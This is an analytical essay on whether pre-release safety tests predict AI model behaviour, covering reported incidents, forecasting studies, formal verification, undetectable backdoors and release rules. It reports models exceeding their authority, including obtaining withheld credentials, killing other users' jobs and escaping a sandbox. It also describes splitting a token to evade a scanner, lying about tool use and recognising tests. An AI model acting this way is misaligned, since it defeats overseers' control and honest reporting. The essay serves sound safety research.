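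The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the release, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It also overrode the one warning it had. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered overriding that warning the biggest mistake.

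The A/B test was probably worse than useless for detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating, so a flattering model would tend to do well in both. Good ratings were a fair sign that people enjoyed using the model, but they were probably more likely if the model was sycophantic than if it wasn't (a likelihood ratio above 1), so they should have made OpenAI slightly more suspicious.

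### Twenty-four hours with Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. In February 2026, it made an exception for Mythos Preview. According to the system card, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. They ran an automated audit, repeated it with the model's awareness of testing suppressed, and replayed a week of real coding requests. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused.

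The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on 24 February, and Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It published internal technical material on a public web page while preparing it for a colleague. In several cases, it obtained credentials and other resources that Anthropic had withheld.

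The team's conclusion may still have been correct. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts on tasks people had given it, not pursuing a hidden goal. But the test was meant to make sure that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems, and a model can damage them without having a hidden goal.

The test was too weak to settle the wider question. Anthropic explains that its automated auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions, that a small test group can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that a one-day limit encouraged staff to look for blatant failures. Attempts to get around restrictions were also rare. Monitoring later found them in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. At exactly 0.01%, the team would have needed about 30,000 responses from similar work for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour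 appeared in less than 0.0002% of responses, so the same chance of seeing it would have required at least 1.5 million responses.

Comparing Mythos Preview's rate of misbehaviour with those of earlier models would also have been misleading. It misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6, yet Anthropic thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. Mythos Preview could do more damage when it misbehaved, and staff gave it more freedom because it was usually reliable.

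### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) similarly reports that the company paused internal use of a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods, after the model behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured.

In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's public instructions said to submit them to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them while its program was running, and openly explained that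 it was doing this to get past the scanner.

The existing tests were too weak because OpenAI had designed them for models that stop sooner. A test that ended after half an hour would have missed the escape from the sandbox, just as a test with a low token budget can miss a model's ability to hack a network.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, since each step may look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. That rating seems too low for one miss, a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no harm only because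 it timed out.

OpenAI gives no detection rate for the replay, which covered only failures it already knew about. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use, although that use was limited and involved only this model.

### The release that tests stopped

In September 2026, internal testing led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could press on with a task without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

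This result counts against the claim that the model was safe enough to release. OpenAI accepted it at some commercial cost, the day before its annual developer conference. The tests may have worked partly because OpenAI knew what to look for after its long-horizon model had also misbehaved by exceeding instructions.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that an OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. Without the scores and the number of runs, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much worse it did or how much of the difference was due to chance. Nobody can check whether the results predicted the model's behavior in public use either, because the public never got access to it.

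### Forecasts checked against real traffic

These cases show how tests can fail or succeed, but not how accurate they usually are. OpenAI researchers measured accuracy in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the new model was released, the same grader counted the same behaviours in real conversations.

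The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly. They revised the forecasts after the release, once they had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results from real use.

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 behaviours, from the most accurate forecast to the least.

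| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
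| Using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But the forecast for the calculator trick was 21 times too low. Based on that forecast, OpenAI would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

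A forecast should also do better than assuming that nothing will change. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but did no better on the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance. That score had slightly favoured the simulation until they corrected a copying mistake in one number. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because selecting behaviours that changed guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

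The simulation predicted changes better than a more ordinary safety test, which used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, the rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 instances. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts predicted only seven, about as many as guessing would.

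Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts involved extremist content. All four models had clean results on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real conversations, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2, and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The lowest of these rates are based on very few cases, but the clean results did not predict the later rise with GPT-5.4.

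Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When the researchers removed this source of error by simulating GPT-5.4 on both old and new conversations, the largest remaining gap was about a factor of 2.5. Better engineering might therefore make the forecasts much more accurate, as long as people keep using the models in similar ways.

The study covers only reasoning models in ChatGPT and users who let OpenAI use their data. It excludes business customers, software that connects to the models directly, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files. It also simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show a model going wrong over several hours. The same grader judged both the forecasts and the real conversations, so any kind of failure it can't detect would be missing from both and wouldn't count as a forecasting error.

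The researchers have begun to simulate coding work by OpenAI's own staff, using about 120,000 sessions. One AI model imitates the tools, with access to a copy of the code as it was at the time. Another model, shown a real session and a simulated one, could do no better than guess which was real. Accurate forecasts would be especially useful here because Mythos Preview caused trouble in this kind of work. So far, the researchers have shown that simulated sessions with GPT-5.4 give similar rates to real ones with the same model. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but did not compare them with its behaviour in use.

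Outside evaluators can't see private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested forecasts based on public ones from 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could therefore mean a real rate of anywhere from about one to 110. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they can't show that a model meets a strict limit. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use and long tasks than for the others.

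### What the record leaves out

Companies wrote about these four cases because something unusual had happened. Nobody publishes an investigation when a model passes its tests and causes no trouble, so three misses and one success don't show that safety tests usually fail.

Suppose that, besides the three misses, 30 models passed their tests and nobody reported a problem after release. The tests would seem to have been right 30 times out of 33, or 91%. If ten of those 30 models had serious flaws that nobody noticed, the true figure would be 61%. Even 91% would be weak evidence of the tests' sensitivity, the share of bad models they catch, because the public record contains very few examples of tests catching a bad model.

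Nearly all the details also come from the developers. Mythos Preview and the long-horizon model misbehaved mostly inside the companies that made them, so outsiders might never have heard about many of the incidents if Anthropic and OpenAI had not disclosed them.

Safeguards added after a test make the test's prediction harder to check. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI's evaluations could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI says it also added stronger protections against misuse before the release. If nobody uses Astra in a serious attack, the tests may have overstated the danger, or the protections may have worked. The same problem arises with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic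 retrained after the early incidents and then gave only to selected partners.

### Release as a further test

A developer can also test a model by releasing it to a few people, monitoring what it does, and widening access only if nothing goes wrong. This gives evidence from real tasks instead of staged ones. In both the Mythos Preview and long-horizon cases, limited use exposed failures before the models reached the public.

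If monitoring finds no failures in the first stage of a release, the strength of that evidence depends on how much people used the model and what share of failures the monitor catches. If the monitor catches a share s of failures and finds none in n conversations, the failure rate is below about 3/(n × s), with 95% confidence. For example, if a monitor that catches 30% of failures finds none in 10 million conversations, the failure rate is below about one in a million. This assumes that later use resembles the first stage and that the monitor is equally good at catching each kind of failure.

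By the same arithmetic, if the model fails once in a million conversations, about ten failures will have happened by the time the monitor has a 95% chance of catching at least one. For the most serious harms, a developer therefore needs strong evidence before the first stage begins.

Staged release also fails if nobody measures the relevant behaviour. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and it made the update look better. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find unexpected misbehaviour from the way users respond. This could reveal problems no one had thought to test for, but would probably work less well for sycophancy, because people who enjoy being flattered have little reason to complain.

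The first users of a system may differ from later ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. Approved organisations are unlikely to attack anyone, so a first stage without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about misuse. A few days is also a short time to notice rare failures.

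OpenAI argues that tests before release will always miss something, so developers should learn from limited, monitored use. Its long-horizon model is a good example, because the company could pause access and fix the problems. But developers can also use this argument to excuse releasing too early. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised an earlier company post for favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, clean results would be enough for a release even if the tests were unlikely to find the danger.

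Developers can correct a mistake after release only if they can withdraw the model. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so testing before release is its last chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

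## Can proof or a look inside the model verify what testing cannot?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so its developer would ideally prove before release that it is safe even in cases nobody has tried. Engineers call this formal verification. They define the system, its permitted inputs and a specification mathematically, then have a computer check a proof that the system meets the specification on all those inputs.

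Suppose a tiny neural network decides how hard a robot arm pushes. Its inputs are the arm's target position x₁ and its current position x₂, both between 0 and 1. It has two units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and it adds their outputs:

force = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The specification is that the force never exceeds 1.5 newtons. A tester could try a million pairs of positions and still miss most of them, but a verifier works with whole ranges. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the force is at most 2 newtons. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows both units to reach their maximum at once. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs zero and the first outputs at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the roles are reversed. The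 force is at most 1 newton in both cases, which proves the specification.

No sample of tests could establish this claim, because it covers infinitely many inputs. But the proof assumes that both positions lie between 0 and 1. If a broken sensor reports a target of 5, the arm may push with 5 newtons. The proof also covers only force, and a gentle push can still injure someone if the arm is holding a scalpel.

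### How large a network can people verify?

Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their solver could skip most of the cases, and they used it to check a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made of 45 networks with 300 units and about 13,000 weights each.

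Later tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually prove something narrow, for example that no slight change to the pixels of one picture will change its label, though the label may still be wrong.

Proofs about transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are more modest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Knowledge of how the networks worked made shorter proofs possible, but gaps in that knowledge weakened the guarantees. Leading language models are many orders of magnitude larger, and their tasks are much harder to define.

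### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A proof of safety needs a precise definition of safety, which even unlimited computing power would not supply. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of both. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

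Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless think that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit.

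"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Automated red teaming is at level 4, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model.

The proposal does not require anyone to understand the AI system. For example, an AI system could design a controller for a vehicle, which would run it only if it came with a valid proof. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a short program can check it. The vehicle would also monitor whether the assumptions in its world model still held, and switch to a simpler backup system if they did not.

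The world may be too complicated to model this accurately, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model has at least a 0.999ⁿ probability of being safe in reality over n steps. This minimum is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so a system that acts for a long time needs an extremely accurate model.

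They also argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated plan to harm people, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover every way the harm could happen, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is an advantage over a test whose assumptions are unstated, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

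People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest instead proving that a system is safe for every human behaviour in some broad set. But the broader the set, the less anyone can prove. For example, if the set includes a reader leaving the oven on overnight, no one can prove that a chatbot's cake recipe is harmless.

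Andrew Dickson made a similar criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems that are far too complex to model precisely and whose starting conditions nobody can measure well enough. The proposal partly concedes this, noting that even a perfect understanding of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without data about human cells.

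By 2026, the general version was still mostly a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models that a computer can both learn and verify, with early results for some of the parts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that only runtime monitoring had reached production use, and that the guarantees from such monitoring cover one or a few steps at a time. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete the whole task safely.

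### Proofs about software that AI writes

Formal verification has advanced further where the specification is easier to write. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build programs that check the answers of automated solvers. Security analysts use such solvers to show, for instance, that a system has no attack path. If the solver wrongly reports that no path exists, the error is dangerous because the answer alone gives analysts nothing to inspect. The solver must therefore also output a certificate, a list of small reasoning steps that a checker can verify.

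The agents wrote about 87,000 lines of code for the three main checkers and 45,000 lines of mathematical theory and proof. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. Proof-checking software confirmed that the checkers accept only valid certificates. The project also found that four existing solvers sometimes wrongly answer "no", and that a fifth can produce a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given.

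These proofs hold whether the model that wrote the software was honest, careless or malicious, so nobody has to verify the model. But they guarantee nothing about the model's next piece of work. Most of the gaps Philipp found were in the parts of the system around the proofs. In one test, a deliberately altered checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected and still passed verification, because the proof did not yet cover the code that printed the verdict. An agent told to attack the system changed the same code and then reported that it had created nothing. If a specification permits a backdoor, a correct proof will not rule it out, and only a careful human reader can stop it.

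AI could write the specifications too, but someone would still have to check that they mean what was intended. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated specification would give false assurance.

### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that theory makes verification impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have. The theorem appears in papers such as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026).

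*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper has three rules: a program must never open a safe, never reveal a secret, and always answer a request eventually. The first rule is already impossible to verify in every case. For example, one program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. If the safe opens, the gatekeeper has proof of a violation, but no method can produce a proof of safety for every safe program. Tests of "never" claims have the same limit, but here it applies even to a gatekeeper who can read all the code and think for as long as necessary. The other two rules are harder still, because no method can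 confirm every violation of them either.

A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit expires. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that exhaustive checking works for programs with limited steps and memory. Such checking can be very slow, though. Pérez-Acle describes a program that works out the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. A gatekeeper who is never wrong must take about as long to judge this program as the program takes to run. Allowing uncertain answers doesn't remove the difficulty. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a well-calibrated checker must decline to judge some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

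These results show that every method fails on some program, not that any particular system is unverifiable. Many other programs can still be easy to verify, such as the robot arm's network. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle came from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. A gatekeeper can also refuse any program that arrives without a proof. This will exclude some safe programs, but it will never admit an unsafe one if the proof rules and the specification are right.

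A language model produces a single reply in a limited number of steps, so the main obstacle to verifying its replies is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. The undecidability theorems apply more directly to agents that write and run their own programs.

### Estimates from inside the model

Evaluators who can't prove anything about a large model might still learn more from its internals than from its answers. Srivastava, whose bounds show how hidden triggers defeat black-box tests, also offers a positive result for evaluators with internal access. It assumes that the model has two hidden states, trigger and no trigger, that a probe detects the state with known accuracy, and that evaluators have samples from real use. If the probe is right a share α₀ of the time without the trigger and α₁ of the time with it, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. Srivastava claims that evaluators can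 estimate the average harm in use to within r, with at most a probability η of a larger error, from

18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples. With a probe that is right 90% of the time in both states, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 1.5 million samples. The formula does not depend on how rare the trigger was in testing.

The proof is mistaken because it corrects for the probe's errors without allowing for how rare the trigger is in use. Suppose the trigger appears in 1% of uses, and the model always does harm when it appears and never otherwise. About 92% of the inputs the probe flags are then false alarms. The correction puts the harm on trigger inputs at 0.09 instead of 1, and the overall estimate is slightly below zero, however many samples the evaluators collect.

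Weighting the correction by how often the probe flags an input would fix this step, but the assumptions would still be hard to meet. Evaluators can measure a probe's accuracy only on models with known triggers, and it may be less accurate when the trigger is unknown. They also have no samples from real use before release. If they had them and could score the harm in each, they could average the scores instead, which would need only about 18,000 samples for the same precision.

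*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a model would produce an output too rare to appear in a test. The first uses the model's weights to search for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having chosen those inputs. The second fits a simple statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that activity would lead to the output. On transformers with one to four layers, both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and the search method gave the best.

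These are estimates, not guaranteed bounds. The outputs were single tokens, and the researchers had defined exactly which inputs the model would receive. A developer would need a comparable description of what millions of users will ask, and a way to recognise harm in its many forms.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Complete access to a model's weights may not reveal a deliberate flaw. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). First, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that testers who only send inputs have practically no chance of finding one that triggers it. The backdoor responds to a digital signature hidden in the input, and only someone with the secret key can produce that signature. But someone who studied the weights might notice the part of the model that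 checks the signature.

The second result covers that case too, but the paper proves it only for two simple kinds of model that rely on random numbers, called random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. The trainer tampers with those numbers but otherwise trains the model as usual. No efficient procedure can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to the full network and its training data. A fast method for proving that a model has no such backdoor would therefore have to fail on nearly all clean models too, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones.

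Both results concern a trainer who plants a flaw on purpose, and both rely on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The second has not been shown for large language models. An auditor who supplied the random numbers and confirmed that the training used them would rule out the second backdoor without having to search the weights for it. So evidence about how a developer built a model can sometimes support a claim that can't be verified by inspecting the finished model.

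### Which claims can each approach verify?

| Approach | Claim it could support | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a small network | Its output stays within a limit on every permitted input | The range of inputs, and the choice of limit |
| Proof about software that AI wrote | The program meets its specification | The specification, the proof checker and the compiler |
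| Guaranteed Safe AI | The risk of a defined harm stays below a stated figure | The world model and the definition of harm |
| Probes and estimates from weights | A defined output is rare, though without strict proof | The sample of inputs, and the accuracy of the method |

The first two can already verify claims in the strict sense, and the third could do so for narrow systems that engineers can model well. None of them can currently verify that a general-purpose model is harmless.

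A developer may do better to verify a smaller system that stands between the model and the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof would hold whatever the model advised and however someone prompted it. It would cover only the specified pathogens and the machines built this way, so people would still have to decide which pathogens to include and keep other machines away from anyone who would misuse them.

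## What should developers and regulators conclude from a clean result?

Nobody can currently prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, so developers and regulators have to make release decisions while some doubt remains. Their response to a clean result should depend on who has the burden of proof and how much doubt they can accept.

### Who has to show what?

Under a permissive default, a developer may release a model unless tests show it is dangerous. Righetti assumes this default when looking for a test result that would convince policymakers. Under a precautionary default, which Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Miotti and Wasil, a developer may release a model only after giving positive evidence that it is safe.

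The choice of default matters most when a test is weak. Suppose outside testers get four days with a model, one of their tools breaks, and they find nothing. Under the permissive default, the release goes ahead just as it would after a careful test. Under the precautionary default, the developer must still provide evidence of safety, and this test provides very little. The permissive default therefore gives developers a reason to limit testers' time and access, because testers then find fewer problems. Developers also hold the weights, the training records and most of the money, so they are usually best placed to produce evidence.

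The precautionary default has drawbacks too. If "evidence of safety" means proof, no developer can supply it, and the rule amounts to a ban on new models. If it means something weaker, regulators have to decide how much evidence is enough, and they will sometimes hold back a harmless and useful model. People rarely notice this loss, because a patient whom the model would have helped never learns of it. In December 2020, Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine nine days before the United States did, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of the disease each day.

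Medicine also shows the harm that the permissive default can do. Kaur recalls that early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, until thalidomide and other failures led regulators to require trials that were large enough and planned in advance. Doctors still considered trials useful, but concluded that a trial supports a claim only as strong as its power to detect harm.

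Competition complicates the choice, because if a careful developer waits while a careless one releases a similar model, the public faces the danger anyway. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but any developer can also use it as an excuse not to wait. thezvi reports that in the autumn of 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of steps the company had taken to its own disadvantage, including delaying Mythos.

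### A rule for releasing a model

Kaur calculates how much evidence is enough to justify release from the losses caused by two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and needlessly delaying a safe one. Let L be the first loss divided by the second, and let P be the probability, after testing, that the model is unsafe. If a needless delay causes a loss of 1, releasing the model has an expected loss of P × L, and delaying it has an expected loss of 1 − P. Releasing is at least as good as delaying when P × L is at most 1 − P, or equivalently when the odds that the model is unsafe, P/(1 − P), are at most 1/L.

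The odds after a test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. A developer should therefore release the model only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

Suppose an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and people initially think the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Release is then justified only if the likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the probability from a safe one, is 0.01 or less. If an unsafe model fails on one request in 100 and a safe one fails half as often, this takes 915 prompts with no failures. If the unsafe model fails on one in 10,000 and the safe one again fails half as often, it takes about 92,000. Both figures would be roughly half as large if a safe model never failed.

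The table shows how the number changes with L and the prior when an unsafe model fails on one request in 1,000 and a safe one fails on one in 2,000.

| Cost of an unsafe release, relative to a needless delay (L) | Clean prompts needed if the prior risk is 5% | Clean prompts needed if the prior risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4,602 |
| 100 | 3,319 | 9,204 |
| 1,000 | 7,921 | 13,806 |
| 10,000 | 12,523 | 18,407 |

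At a 50% prior, raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of prompts needed, so people who disagree widely about the losses may still agree roughly on the size of the test. They have more reason to argue about the failure rate, which affects the number of prompts much more.

The "None" in the table means that someone who starts with enough confidence in the model, and thinks a mistake would be easy enough to fix, may release it without any test. The dispute over the default can therefore reappear as a dispute over the formula's inputs. A developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while other people bear much of the harm from an unsafe release, so a developer that counts only its own losses will choose a smaller L than the public would. Regulators could prevent this by setting L and the prior themselves before anyone sees the results.

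The rule also applies to audits and red teaming. The likelihood ratio of a clean result can't be lower than the share of flawed models that the assessment misses. With L at 100 and a prior risk of 5%, an assessment must therefore catch at least 81% of flawed models. Anthropic's exercises with planted flaws had a combined detection rate of 79%, which would fall just short even if it were a reliable guide to natural flaws. With a prior risk of 50%, the assessment would have to catch 99% of flawed models, and evaluators would need to find 299 planted flaws in a row to show this with 95% confidence.

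One value of L can't cover every kind of failure, because some do far more harm than others. Clymer and colleagues recommend accepting lower probabilities for worse outcomes, as civil aviation does with a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Their example of a limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use. The rule also covers only release and delay, whereas a developer can add safeguards or give access to a few customers first.

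### Joining tests to other evidence

Few tests are strong enough on their own to justify a release when a mistake could be catastrophic. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe. A developer can combine evaluation results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Six British industries already use safety cases.

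Clymer and colleagues propose six steps for an AI safety case:

1. Describe the whole system, including its monitors and human reviewers, and where it will run.
2. Replace "it won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, such as that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service.
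4. Divide the system into parts that people can analyse, such as an agent together with its monitor.
5. Argue that no part is likely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Argue that the parts are also unlikely to cause one by interacting.

Clean results mostly provide evidence for the fifth step. If the model fails a capability test, that can support an argument that it can't cause the harm. If a red team can't get past the monitor, that supports a control argument, which allows that the model might be dangerous without its restrictions. Good behaviour in propensity tests supports a trustworthiness argument, that the model could cause harm but won't. Clymer and colleagues expect developers eventually to need deference arguments too, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have good reason to trust.

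A developer that writes its own safety case can choose the evidence that favours release. Clymer and colleagues therefore want evaluators to review a "risk case" as well, arguing that the system is dangerous. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines it. Under this approach, the developer still has to argue that the system is safe but doesn't have to prove it. However, someone has to pay for a competent team to write the risk case and give that team enough access.

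Several pieces of evidence together help much less if they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and three tests would each catch the flaw 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests are independent, all three would miss a real flaw 0.8% of the time, so three clean results would lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 0.8%.

Now suppose the tests work only if the model doesn't recognise them, and there is a 10% chance that a flawed model recognises all three. It would then pass them all with probability 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1, or 10.7%, and three clean results would leave a risk of 9.7%. Adding more tests of this kind could never bring the risk below 9.1%. A fourth check that caught the flaw 80% of the time, whether or not the model recognised the tests, would cut the risk to 2.1%.

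Kaur makes a similar point using information theory. If a model settles on one strategy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that choice, so no combination of them can provide more information than the choice does.

Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its 2026 Risk Report. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand how people monitor them better, than researchers believe. If so, the tests and the monitoring could fail together. Anthropic intends to maintain parallel lines of argument, which will help to the extent that they don't all depend on what the model knows about its situation. For example, an agent with no network connection can't attack another company over the internet, whether or not it knows it is being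 tested.

### What organisations write and what they do next

The UK's AI Security Institute does not certify models. When it was called the AI Safety Institute (2024), it wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". It offered its feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and said that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' release decisions. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that the science was "too nascent" to provide confident assurances of safety. The institute thought that outside tests could still check companies' claims, help them improve their safeguards and warn governments about new risks.

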